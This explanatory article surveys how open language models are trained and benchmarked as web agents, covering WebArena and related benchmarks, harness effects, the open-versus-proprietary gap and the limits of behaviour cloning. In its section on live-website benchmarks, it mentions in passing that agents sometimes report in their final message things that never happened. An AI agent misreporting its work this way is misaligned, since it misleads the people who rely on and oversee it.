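# Training open language models as web agents with online reinforcement learning

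## What a web agent does and how it is tested

A web agent is a language model that completes tasks in a web browser. A person gives an instruction in ordinary language, for example to change the delivery address on an order. The model receives the current web page, chooses an action such as a click, and receives the resulting page. It repeats this until it ends the attempt or runs out of steps. Software called the harness converts each page into input for the model, converts the model's output into browser commands, and keeps the history of the attempt.

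An open model is one whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and train further, subject to a licence. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are open models. A proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, stays on its owner's servers, and outsiders can use it only through a product or a programming interface. Anyone can build a web agent on a proprietary model by writing instructions for it. But adjusting a model's weights while it attempts thousands of browser tasks requires access to them, so outside researchers do this work on open models.

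### One task, step by step

In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) show an open model they trained successfully finding an online shop's three best-selling products of January 2023. The model starts in the shop's administration site. It receives the instruction and a simplified version of the page's HTML (the code behind the page), with each clickable element numbered. The model is told to reason briefly and then give exactly one action from a list in the prompt.

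The model's first output identifies the "Reports" section in the left sidebar and gives the command `do(action="Click", element="7")`. The harness performs the click and returns the new HTML. The model then clicks element 27, the "Bestsellers" entry in the reports menu. The report needs a period and two dates, and the examples in the prompt show how to fill in this form by selecting "Month" in one field and typing 01/01/2023 in another. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the remaining steps for the same question, which are to enter 31 January as the end date, run the report and check that it has three rows. The model then calls `exit(message)` with the product names as the message, which ends the attempt. This takes about seven actions, while the average for an ideal solution on these websites is closer to ten, according to *WebRL* (Qi, Liu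 and colleagues, 2024).

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides a test environment that can present a page as raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline listing each relevant element's role (such as link or button), text and properties. When the elements are numbered, the agent can click one by giving its number. If the outline contains `[1582] Add to Cart`, the command is `click [1582]`. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) adds numbers to screenshots by drawing a black box with a numerical label around each interactive element before the image goes to the model. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a screenshot along with the page's address, tab information and a short description of what the last action changed, since the screenshot alone may not show that a click failed.

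The available actions vary less. Wei and colleagues allow 11 browser operations, such as clicking, typing, hovering, scrolling, switching tabs and selecting from a drop-down list, plus going back, going forward and exiting. Yang and colleagues give the model 13 tools and let it make several calls in one turn, so it can focus a search box, type a query and press Enter without waiting for a new screenshot after each step.

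Each turn adds another page and another action to the history, and a single page can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Harnesses therefore drop most old pages. Wei and colleagues replace every page but the current one with a short placeholder and keep the full list of actions, while the setup of He and colleagues keeps the three latest observations. In both setups, the model can no longer see a price it read five pages ago unless it wrote the price down, and the prompt in *WebAgent-R1* provides a "Note" comment for this purpose.

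An attempt ends when the model calls the exit command or reaches the step limit, which was 30 steps in the original WebArena experiments and 15 in WebVoyager. Zhou and colleagues also ended an attempt after three invalid actions in a row, or when the model repeated the same action on the same page more than three times. On live websites, a browser or network failure can also end an attempt. The attempt is scored only after it ends.

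### The task as a decision process

Most of these papers describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard five-part mathematical model of acting on incomplete information.

- The state $s_t$ is everything that determines how the website will respond at step $t$: the database, the login session, a half-completed form.
- The observation $o_t$ is the part of the state that reaches the model, such as the HTML or a screenshot.
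- The action $a_t$ is one command from the permitted list.
- The transition $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state. In WebArena it is deterministic, because the website's own code fixes what a click does. On a live site, pop-ups and changing stock make it less predictable.
- The reward $R$ is 1 if the attempt completed the task and 0 otherwise, and it arrives only at the end. This is an outcome reward.

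The best-sellers task shows why "partially observable" is the right description. The shop's database contains the January sales figures from the start, but the opening dashboard doesn't display them. It shows a small sales table with a yoga strap and the quantity 6, which a careless agent could mistake for the answer. Qi and colleagues use an ordinary Markov decision process, a simpler formulation that treats the current HTML and the list of past actions as the state. This makes the mathematics easier but ignores the fact that two pages can look identical while the databases behind them differ.

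The model's role in this process is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$: a rule, with the weights $\theta$, that gives each possible action a probability given the instruction and the history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$. The full record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and outcome, is a trajectory, $\tau$. Training aims to raise the expected reward over a collection of tasks:

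$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \Pr(\text{the attempt succeeds}).$$

The second equality holds because the reward is always 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of a 1. Training therefore aims to raise the success rate on the training tasks, which is the same measure the benchmarks report. But this reward gives very little feedback. An agent that finds the Bestsellers report but mistypes one date gets 0, the same as an agent that never leaves the dashboard.

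### Learning from recordings and learning from attempts

There are two main ways to train the policy. Behaviour cloning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to give high probability to the actions in recorded trajectories from people, scripts or stronger models. In online reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, called rollouts, in a browser during training. A reward marks each rollout as a success or a failure, and an update rule makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely. Many projects use behaviour cloning as a warm start before reinforcement learning.

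Reinforcement learning data can be on-policy, meaning that the current version of the model produced it, or off-policy, meaning that it came from an earlier version or another source. Off-policy training needs fewer new browser attempts, which are slow to produce, because each attempt can be used in several updates. Wei and colleagues argue for on-policy data with a hypothetical case in which the agent must log out of an account in one task and edit the account's profile in the next. If the training data came from an older version that never logged out, it contains no example of logging back in, and the agent will keep issuing commands as though it still had access. More generally, a model's behavior determines which situations it encounters, so data from an older version may not cover the situations that the current version encounters.

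### Benchmarks on self-hosted websites

Zhou and colleagues designed WebArena so that different groups could run the same test and get comparable results. They looked through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, picked the four most common kinds of site, and built a working version of each from open-source software: a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum in the style of Reddit, the code-hosting platform GitLab, and the administration site of an online shop. WebArena also includes a map, an offline Wikipedia and a few small tools. Everything runs on the researcher's own machines, and restarting a site from its stored image, which takes up to a minute, undoes any changes an agent made. The agent starts logged in to a user's account. On the shop site, that user has more than 35 past orders, so a question like when they last bought shampoo has a definite answer.

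The benchmark has 812 tasks, generated from 241 templates by filling in different names, dates and products. Some tasks ask for information, some ask the agent to reach a particular page, and some ask it to change something. When a task asks for information, a rule checks whether the answer matches a stored reference exactly or contains certain key phrases. If many wordings would be right, GPT-4 decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. For the other tasks, a small program inspects the website. If the instruction was to post a question about needing a car in New York, the program finds the latest post, checks that its address belongs to the "nyc" forum and looks for the words "a car in NYC" in the body. The agent may take any route to the right end state. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the right answer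 is "N/A". Five computer science graduate students, trying one task from each of 170 templates, completed 78% of them.

Some of the original WebArena tasks had wrong reference answers or needlessly strict rules. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VisualAgentBench*, therefore built WebArena-Lite. They selected 165 tasks with different templates, dropped those that span several websites, and corrected 39 of the rest (another passage in the paper gives 30). One correction changed the driving time from Pittsburgh to Philadelphia from 5 hours 47 minutes to 8 hours 33 minutes. Others accept any answer that contains the right name. WebArena-Lite covers the shop, the shop's administration site, the forum, GitLab and the map. Most of the reinforcement learning work on open text-based agents reports results on it, partly because it leaves 647 WebArena tasks free for training. Each template yields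 3.3 tasks on average, so many of those training tasks probably differ from a test task only in details such as the date or product. A score on WebArena-Lite therefore measures competence on five familiar websites and is weak evidence of how an agent would do on its first visit to an unfamiliar one.

### Benchmarks on live websites

Real websites offer far more variety than WebArena, but tasks on them are harder to score because the right answer may change from day to day and outsiders can't query, say, an airline's database to check what the agent did. Live benchmarks therefore rely on people or on a judge, a model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task.

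He et al. built the WebVoyager benchmark alongside an agent of the same name. It has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights. GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the tasks from a set of examples, and the researchers checked them by hand. They left out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a stable reference answer; for the rest, the reference is one of several possible answers. People did the main scoring. A GPT-4V judge, given the task, the agent's response and the last few screenshots, agreed with them 85.3% of the time.

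Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Illusion of Progress?* that many of these tasks need little more than a Google search. Their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They began with 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection of human-written tasks, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. The final set combines surviving tasks with rewritten and new ones. Tasks that take a person up to 5 steps are rated easy (83 tasks), those that take 6 to 10 are medium (143), and those that take 11 or more are hard (74). Each task starts on a given website, and in the original experiments the researchers prompted agents not to use Google Search, so the score reflects how well agents navigate the site itself.

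At least two people labelled each trajectory in that study. To make scoring cheaper, Xue and colleagues built a judge called WebJudge, which lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. It ignores the agent's final message because agents sometimes report things that never happened. WebJudge agrees with people about 85% of the time. Its errors run in both directions and partly cancel, so the success rates it measured differed from the human ones by 3.8 percentage points on average.

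*DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is narrower, covering only shopping, and its requests are more demanding. The researchers started from 50 real shopping requests and had GPT-4o write variations and then add conditions over five rounds, such as a brand, a minimum customer rating or a preference for the lowest price. They chose 150 of the resulting 600 requests, 30 each for books, electronics, home, fashion and sports. A GPT-4o judge checks the product's attributes, the search filters and the sorting order separately, and the task counts as a success only if the agent satisfied every condition in the request. The judge and human annotators agreed on overall success in 86% of cases.

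### What a success rate means

A success rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks that the agent completed, with one attempt at each unless a paper says otherwise. Some papers also report pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of k attempts, which is higher. Neither number reflects partial progress or how many steps the agent took. Both depend on the checker, which can mark a right answer as a failure because it is in the wrong format, as Gan and colleagues document.

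The score also depends on the whole setup, not just the model. *Online Mind2Web*, a leaderboard page from the HAL team at Princeton University, lists several models twice, once for each of two harnesses, with different results. A longer step limit or a switch from HTML to screenshots can change the score too.

Chance also affects the measured success rate. The table gives the standard error, the typical size of this chance error, for an agent whose true success rate is 50%, assuming the tasks are independent draws.

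| Benchmark | Tasks | Websites | Main scoring method | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | Self-hosted | Rules and programs | 1.8 points |
| WebArena-Lite | 165 | Five, self-hosted | Rules and programs | 3.9 points |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 15, live | People or a judge | 2.0 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136, live | People or a judge | 2.9 points |
| DeepShop | 150 | Live shops | Judge | 4.1 points |

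On WebArena-Lite or DeepShop, a lead of three or four points from a single run is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

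## Why open models lagged behind proprietary ones, and how large the gap is now

In 2024 open models did poorly on browser tasks, and proprietary models did only somewhat better. Qi and colleagues reported that GPT-4-Turbo completed 17.6% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o 13.9% and the open Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters, or weights) 4.8%. Scores on the full WebArena were similar. Zhou and colleagues reported 14.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, and Steel.dev's leaderboard of published results lists the open Llama 3 at 3.3% for the 8B version and 7.0% for the 70B version. The older Llama 2 completed no WebArena tasks in preliminary runs for *WorkArena* (2024), a study of agents doing office work.

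All of these scores are for untrained models, meaning models that researchers ran as released, without further browser training. The makers may have included browser data in their own training, and by 2026 many probably did.

A year later, the proprietary models had widened their lead. In tests by Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 completed 39.4% of WebArena-Lite and the smaller o4-mini completed 36.9%. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The best open model without further training in these tests was Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, at 22.4%. But Qwen2.5-32B, an open non-reasoning model, scored 16.9%, higher than GPT-4o. Part of the 2024 gap therefore came from comparing an 8B model with proprietary models that were probably much larger.

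### What held the open models back

Qi and colleagues mainly blame a scarcity of "decision-centric data" in the training of open models. Ordinary web text shows what a page contains, but seldom which buttons a person pressed, and in what order, to complete a task. This explanation is plausible but hard to test directly, because OpenAI does not publish the data behind GPT-4o. There is indirect evidence from models trained on the missing kind of data. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B both reached about 20% on WebArena-Lite after behaviour cloning on recorded attempts. From this result, Wei and colleagues suspect that off-the-shelf models lack knowledge of HTML and of how websites work. They also suspect that size is not the problem, since the 3B and 8B models scored about the same.

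Size does seem to matter outside that pair. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the untrained Qwen3.5-9B completed 31.0% of 381 WebArena tasks, while the untrained Qwen3.5-27B, from the same family and generation, completed 41.5%. The idea that the models lacked web knowledge has better support, but the recordings also came from WebArena, so the models may have learned to use a few websites rather than anything general about HTML.

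Badly formed commands may be another cause. Wei and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-3B, without behaviour cloning, tended to leave out required parts of an action. A click command without an element number does nothing, even if the plan behind it is good. This probably explains some of the smallest models' failures, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-4o, which also failed 86% of the tasks. Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026), in *WebChallenger*, avoid the problem by showing the model a numbered list of possible actions and asking only for a number. They found this more reliable than the usual command format for small open models, though they did not measure its effect separately.

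Their experiments also bear on the page-structure explanation. Their harness shows the model a one-line summary of each section of a page and the full text of only the relevant sections. When they instead gave GLM-4-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the whole page in one prompt, the average prompt grew from 1,850 to 8,793 tokens and the model's success rate on WebArena-Lite fell from 58.8% to 41.2%. The model's knowledge of web pages was the same in both conditions, so at least some of the difficulty was in finding the relevant part of a long, cluttered page.

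The last proposed cause is a lack of explicit reasoning. QwQ-32B beat the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B by 5.5 percentage points, but that is only nine tasks, and much of the difference could be chance. In a more informative experiment, Wei and colleagues prompted the same models with and without a "thinking format", an instruction to do some reasoning before each action.

| Model | Success without format | Success with format | Interactions without | Interactions with |
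|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (open) | 3.2% | 6.1% | 6 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | 4.8% | 8.5% | 7 | 11 |
| o4-mini (proprietary) | 15.9% | 36.9% | 5 | 10 |

The format roughly doubled every model's success rate. Since o4-mini started higher, its lead over Llama-3.1-8B grew from 11 points to 28. Llama-3.1-8B gained only about six tasks. The models took more turns but did not write longer responses (o4-mini went from 56 tokens per turn to 57). For o4-mini, the extra turns often led to a solution. Qwen2.5-3B nearly tripled its number of turns and still failed 94% of the tasks, so its extra turns mostly did not help. A prompt can get a model to use abilities it already has, but these small models had few such abilities.

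The experiment also suggests that the early scores of proprietary models are less reliable than they seemed. Without the thinking format, o4-mini scored about as well as GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo had, so testing it only that way would have made a reasoning model seem no better at browsing than its predecessors.

### How much depends on the harness

Steel.dev's notes list the exact model version behind many scores, which allows comparison of different harnesses running the same model. OpenAI's GPT-4o release of 13 May 2024 completed 13.1% of WebArena tasks with the WebArena team's own prompt, 19.2% with a method that searches through several possible courses of action, 23.5% in a harness called BrowserGym, and 37.2% in a more elaborate one called WebPilot. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 14.9% with the original prompt, or 11.7% when the prompt mentioned that some tasks are impossible. It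 scored 35.5% when it chose the actions in Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which extracts routines from earlier attempts and offers them to the model in later tasks.

The gap between a plainly prompted Llama at 5% and a GPT-4 system at 35% reflected differences in harness engineering as much as differences between the models. Researchers built most of the elaborate harnesses of 2024 around proprietary models, so published results made open models look further behind than they were.

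Separating the two effects requires running the same open model in both a plain harness and an elaborate one. Hwang and colleagues did this with GLM-4-32B on WebArena-Lite. The model scored 19.4% in GenericAgent, the basic agent that comes with BrowserGym, and 58.8% in their own harness, with no change to its weights.

Their system works in four steps:

1. Before any task begins, a program clicks through each website and saves a map of its pages, menus and drop-down lists. The program needs no example tasks, and the same map serves every later task on that site.
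2. On each page, the model reads the section summaries, picks the relevant sections, extracts the details it needs and writes a one-paragraph summary.
3. The model chooses an action, and some actions bundle several browser operations. "Submit form" asks the model which fields to fill and what to put in each, and lets it review the form before submitting.
4. When the model wants to stop, a separate prompt asks it either to give a final answer or to report that the task is incomplete, in which case it has to continue.

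Removing the saved map lowered the score to 51.2%, and removing the bundled actions lowered it to 49.1%. The map gives the system an advantage over agents that start with no knowledge of a site, but even without it the system scored far higher than the plain harness.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that open agents lag behind proprietary ones because of poor agent design rather than weak models. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. Replacing GLM-4-32B with GPT-5 in their harness raised the score by 10 points to 68.7%, while switching from the plain harness to theirs added 39 points. But they did not run GPT-5 in the plain harness, so the better harness may have narrowed the gap between the two models or raised both scores equally. The 10-point difference amounts to about 16 tasks, 9 of them on the map site, and the two models scored the same on the forum.

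### The gap in late 2026

WebTactix, the top entry among the 52 systems on Steel.dev's WebArena leaderboard, uses an open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 685 billion parameters. It explores several routes through a site in parallel and combines what it finds. Its developers count 594 successes and 205 failures, a success rate of 74.3%. This leaves out 13 tasks that had no valid evaluation result; counting them as failures would give 73.2%. The next two systems use Google's Gemini 3 Pro (71.6%) and GPT-5 (71.2%). The order of the first three means little, since each team ran its own evaluation and the newest proprietary models are not on the list.

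Some simpler open systems also perform respectably. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, reached 58.9% in February 2026 by operating the browser without external tools. OpenAI's proprietary agent Operator had scored about the same (58.1%) thirteen months earlier. On the full WebArena, Hwang and colleagues got 56.3% from GLM-4-32B, with a small open vision model to describe images. NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Bolt reached 50.3%, and a version compressed to about 24 gigabytes did equally well.

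The gap looks wider when one team tests all the models itself. In *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's MAI-UI team corrected wrong reference answers and faulty checking scripts in WebArena, then measured 71.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 69.5% for GPT-5.5, 65.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55.8% for the open Kimi K2.6. The team says the Kimi K2.5 score also came from a corrected setup, so it is not strictly comparable with older leaderboard scores.

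The newest comparison is *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026), which has 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted applications modelled on services such as Slack, Gmail, Figma and Airbnb. Every task has its own template, about a third require more than one application, and 79 depend on audio or video. The researchers removed candidate tasks that an agent solved on the first attempt, which lowers scores. In the November 2026 version, GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 share the lead at 62.3%, followed by two open models, Kimi 3.1 Pro at 60.7% (one passage gives 60.3%) and Qwen 3.8 Max Prime at 55.7%. These results replace those in an earlier abstract, where Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 37.0% and no open model scored above 27.7%.

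Kimi 3.1 Pro is about five tasks behind out of 300, which is well within chance error. The gap is larger on tasks that span several applications, where it scores 49.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 55.2%, but there are only 96 of those tasks.

Much of the jump since the earlier abstract came with new harnesses. All the top scores come from coding agents, programs that developers normally use to have a model write software, with browser control added. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% in GenericAgent and 48.0% in one of these coding agents. Kerboua and colleagues caution that such differences mix the effects of model, harness and tools. (The GenericAgent version of Gemini received audio and video directly, for example, while the other received transcripts and still frames.)

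The table collects the comparisons in which one team tested untrained models of both kinds.

| Benchmark and setup | Best proprietary model | Best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite, thinking format, 2025 | o3, 39.4% | QwQ-32B, 22.4% | 17.0 points |
| WebArena-Lite, WebChallenger harness, 2026 | GPT-5, 68.7% | GLM-4-32B, 58.8% | 9.9 points |
| WebArena, corrected, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 71.9% | Kimi K2.6, 55.8% | 16.1 points |
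| WebArena-Pro, GenericAgent, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30.3% | Gemma 4 31B, 30.3% | none |
| WebArena-Pro, coding agents, 2026 | GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, 62.3% | Kimi 3.1 Pro, 60.7% | 1.6 points |

The best open models have nearly caught up on this kind of test, but the strongest proprietary models may be further ahead than the last row suggests, because Kerboua and colleagues did not test Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the company's larger open model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though that judgement covers much more than browsing.

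The gap is also wider on longer tasks. The MAI-UI team reports results on two benchmarks that test desktop rather than browser work. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% and the best open model, MiniMax M3, 75.2%. On OSWorld-v2, where tasks often take more than a hundred steps, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks and the best open models 4.6%. The comparison somewhat favours Claude, which could take several actions per turn while the open models took one.

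Proprietary models probably lead open ones on live websites, but the evidence is too thin to establish the gap to within ten points. Steel.dev lists GPT-5.4 at 93.0% on Online-Mind2Web and a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5%, against roughly 30% for an old open baseline. Hwang and colleagues got 51.0% with GLM-4-32B, scored by people. The proprietary scores come from different judges, and the choice of judge can change a score substantially. For example, Yutori's Navigator agent got 78.7% from human raters and 64.7% from WebJudge.

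### Small open models are a different matter

Few people have the hardware to run, let alone train, an open model with a trillion parameters. Most reinforcement learning work in this field starts from models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, and for models of that size the gap remains large in most tests. On WebArena-Pro, Qwen 3.5 9B completed 5.0% of the tasks and Qwen 3.8 27B completed 15.7%. Gemma 4 31B is the exception, scoring level with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same harness. Kerboua and colleagues did not test any of these small models in the coding agents, so it is unknown how much a better harness would help them on that benchmark.

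Qwen3.5-9B completed 31.0% of WebArena tasks in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, but only 5.0% of tasks on WebArena-Pro. WebArena-Pro is harder, which may explain the whole drop. The model may also have
been more familiar with WebArena, which has been public since 2023, long enough for material about its websites and tasks to enter training data. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) raised the same concern after a newer version of GPT-4o scored 31.4% on WebArena, compared with 23.5% for an older version in a very similar harness. The researchers could not tell whether the gain came from better reasoning or from benchmark material in the training data. Rising WebArena scores among untrained models may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark, and Qwen3.5-9B's much lower score on unfamiliar applications is a good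 reason not to treat its 31.0% as a general level of skill.

### Why people still want small open agents

Proprietary agents work well and large open models nearly match them, so the usual reason for training a small model is cost. Open models are not always cheaper, however. Kerboua and colleagues recorded what they paid for each run of 300 tasks, which comes to about $0.55 per task for the proprietary GPT 6.1 Sol, $1.13 for Kimi 3.1 Pro, $1.29 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $2.30 for the open Qwen 3.8 Max Prime. Prices also vary widely among open models on general tests. The Decoder reported $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.32 for GLM-5.2, with Kimi K3 costing far more than either.

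The savings come from small models. Kerboua and colleagues used Qwen 3.6 27B as a judge, and judging 300 attempts cost them less than $4, or just over a cent each. An agent of that size would cost more, because browsing takes more work than judging. Steel.dev's rule of thumb for a small model is a price below $0.15 per million tokens, while GPT-5 comes to about $3.44 on the same measure. The difference is negligible for someone whose agent checks one booking a week, but a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would pay about $5,500 a day at the rate for GPT 6.1 Sol.

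An elaborate harness can make a small model useful without any training, but it uses extra compute on every task. The system of Hwang and colleagues used 47 million tokens for 165 tasks, or about 285,000 per task, because it calls the model many times for every page. Training takes a lot of compute once, but if it teaches a model to find the right part of a page unaided, every later task needs fewer calls.

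Privacy is the simplest argument for open models. A useful web agent works inside logged-in accounts, so the pages it reads contain orders, messages and customer records. With a proprietary model, each of those pages goes to the model's owner. An organisation can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines. In practice this favours small models, since renting a trillion-parameter open model from a hosting company means sending the pages to that company.

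Results on proprietary models are also hard for researchers to reproduce. Steel.dev's notes give many examples. One team reported a score for a version of GPT-4o that does not match any release OpenAI has documented. Another named only a "preview" label, which OpenAI could point at a new model at any time. OpenAI retired its GPT-4 Vision preview in December 2024, so no one can rerun experiments that depended on it. Hosted open models have a similar problem. The "deepseek-chat" label now points to a different model from the one WebTactix used, but the original DeepSeek-V3.2 weights can still be downloaded.

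Finally, anyone who has a model's weights can keep training it. A business could adapt an agent to internal software that no outside developer has seen, and train it again when the software changes. Small models have plenty of room to improve this way. After fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model and training it with online reinforcement learning, the MAI-UI team reported a score of 73.6% on its corrected version of WebArena, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's score.

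## Learning from recorded demonstrations, and its limits

The simplest way to train an open model further is behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded actions. This requires a set of good recordings, but no reward and no browser during training. Several of the best small web agents of 2025 and 2026 were trained only this way, so reinforcement learning has to be judged against what imitation can already do.

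### What the model learns from a recording

A recording of ten actions gives ten training examples. Each one pairs the history up to some step, $h_t$, with the action $a_t$ that the demonstrator took next. The loss that Wei and colleagues use, which is the quantity that training reduces, is an average over all these examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(h_t, a_t) \in \mathcal{D}} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

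where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is their number and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. If the model gives the recorded click a probability of 0.9, the loss on that example is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.3. Training adjusts the weights until the recorded actions become likely. In practice an action is a short string of tokens, and the loss covers every token of the command along with any reasoning recorded before it. The page is only input.

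This loss does not depend on whether the model completes the task. In the best-sellers task, typing the wrong month into the date field makes the whole attempt fail, but it barely changes the loss because it is only one or two wrong tokens among hundreds. A model that prefers a different route to the same report would have a higher loss, even if that route worked just as well. And because every history in $\mathcal{D}$ comes from the demonstrator, the loss does not measure what the model does on pages it could reach only by making a mistake.

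A model can therefore have a low training loss and still be a poor agent. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Xing Han Lù and Siva Reddy compared recordings made by two of Google's models. The recordings from Gemini 3 Flash gave a lower training loss than those from Gemini 3 Pro, but an 8B model trained on the Flash recordings completed 24.9% of WebArena tasks, compared with 36.2% for one trained on the Pro recordings.

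### How small errors add up

Suppose that a task takes ten steps, that the agent gets each step right with the same probability, that errors are independent, and that a single wrong step ruins the attempt. An agent that is 95% reliable per step then succeeds with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time. Longer tasks are much less forgiving:

| Steps in the task | 90% per step | 95% per step | 99% per step |
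|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

Some web tasks take about fifty steps. In *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025), an automated system shopped for lists of three to seven items on real websites, and its successful runs averaged 51 actions.

Neither assumption is quite true. Many browser mistakes are easy to undo with the back button, which makes real agents better than the table suggests. But a mistake also takes the agent to a page unlike any in its training recordings, where another mistake is more likely, so errors tend to cluster. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether the agent has learned to recover from mistakes.

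Recordings rarely teach an agent to recover from its own mistakes. A competent demonstrator makes few mistakes, and those may not be the ones the student will make. Researchers then throw out most of the recordings in which things went wrong. Awadallah and colleagues dropped any run in which the agent was stuck in a loop more than three times in a row, which removed up to a quarter of the completed shopping-list runs.

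Keeping the bad recordings makes the student worse, because behaviour cloning copies their mistakes too. When Lù and Reddy left the failed attempts in their training set, the student's score on WebArena fell from 41.5% to 37.0%. The effect was worse in *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), where a 4B model trained on the raw recordings scored 24.0% on Online-Mind2Web, slightly below the 25.7% it had scored before training. With cleaned recordings, the same pipeline gave 33.3%.

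The recordings used to train Fara-7B include some recoveries from mistakes. One model, the orchestrator, compares the screenshots before and after each action by a second model. If the action had no effect or the run is stuck in a loop, the orchestrator changes the plan and the second model tries something else. These recoveries cover only the mistakes these models happened to make.

### Early results on WebArena-Lite

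In the clearest early test of plain imitation, Qi and colleagues trained Llama and GLM models on public demonstrations that people had made on the WebArena websites, covering about 1,000 instructions. Wei and colleagues, who used the same data, describe it as 9,460 trajectories, but this is probably a count of individual steps. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) counts 9,415 "samples" after converting the data to another format. That is nine or ten per instruction, about the number of steps in one solution.

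| Model | No further training | Behaviour cloning | Filtered behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 20.6% | 23.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 6.1% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.7% | 23.0% | not tested |

Cloning raised the number of tasks Llama-3.1-8B solved from 8 to 34 out of 165. The 70B model, with almost nine times as many parameters, solved 38, and a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. If size hardly mattered, the recordings were probably the limit. The 8B model also improved unevenly, going from 0% to 36.8% on the forum but only from 3.3% to 6.7% on GitLab.

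Filtered behaviour cloning adds one step. Researchers collect attempts, keep those that succeeded, and clone only them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FBC}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R(\tau) \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

Since the reward $R(\tau)$ is 0 or 1, failed attempts drop out of the training data. When the attempts come from the model itself, this filtering is already a crude form of reinforcement learning, though Qi and colleagues class it as reinforcement learning in one passage and as imitation in another. The model learns nothing from its failures, and therefore nothing from tasks it never solves. Every step of a successful attempt also gets equal credit, including a pointless scroll. In these tests, filtering added four solved tasks for each of the two models, a gain small enough to be due to chance, while the team's full reinforcement learning method brought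 the same 8B model to 42.4%.

### How cloned agents fail

Qi and colleagues noticed that cloned models repeat themselves. On tasks that involved analysing a table in the shop's administration site, the models issued "Scroll Down" over and over and never got to the answer. A likely reason is that long pages in the recordings need several scrolls in a row, so another scroll becomes the most probable action after a scroll, and the loss never penalised a model for scrolling too many times.

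The team sorted failures into four types, which were failing to recover from an error, getting stuck midway, stopping at the wrong page, and never making a reasonable attempt. Their reinforcement learning method had an especially large advantage over cloning in avoiding getting stuck midway, which usually meant repeating an action that achieved nothing. In one example of recovery, the map site couldn't handle a search for "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance", so the agent trained with reinforcement learning shortened the query to "Pharmacy near CMU" and tried again. A weaker agent would repeat the failed search.

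Cloned models also did noticeably worse as tasks got longer. Qi and colleagues measured a task's length by the shortest successful attempt from any of their models and left out tasks that none of them solved. They attribute the decline to the loss, which treats each step separately and ignores its effect on the rest of the attempt. That is plausible, but any agent that makes occasional errors will do worse on longer tasks, as the table of probabilities shows. In their results, an agent trained with DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, also struggled beyond ten steps, so cloning is not the only cause.

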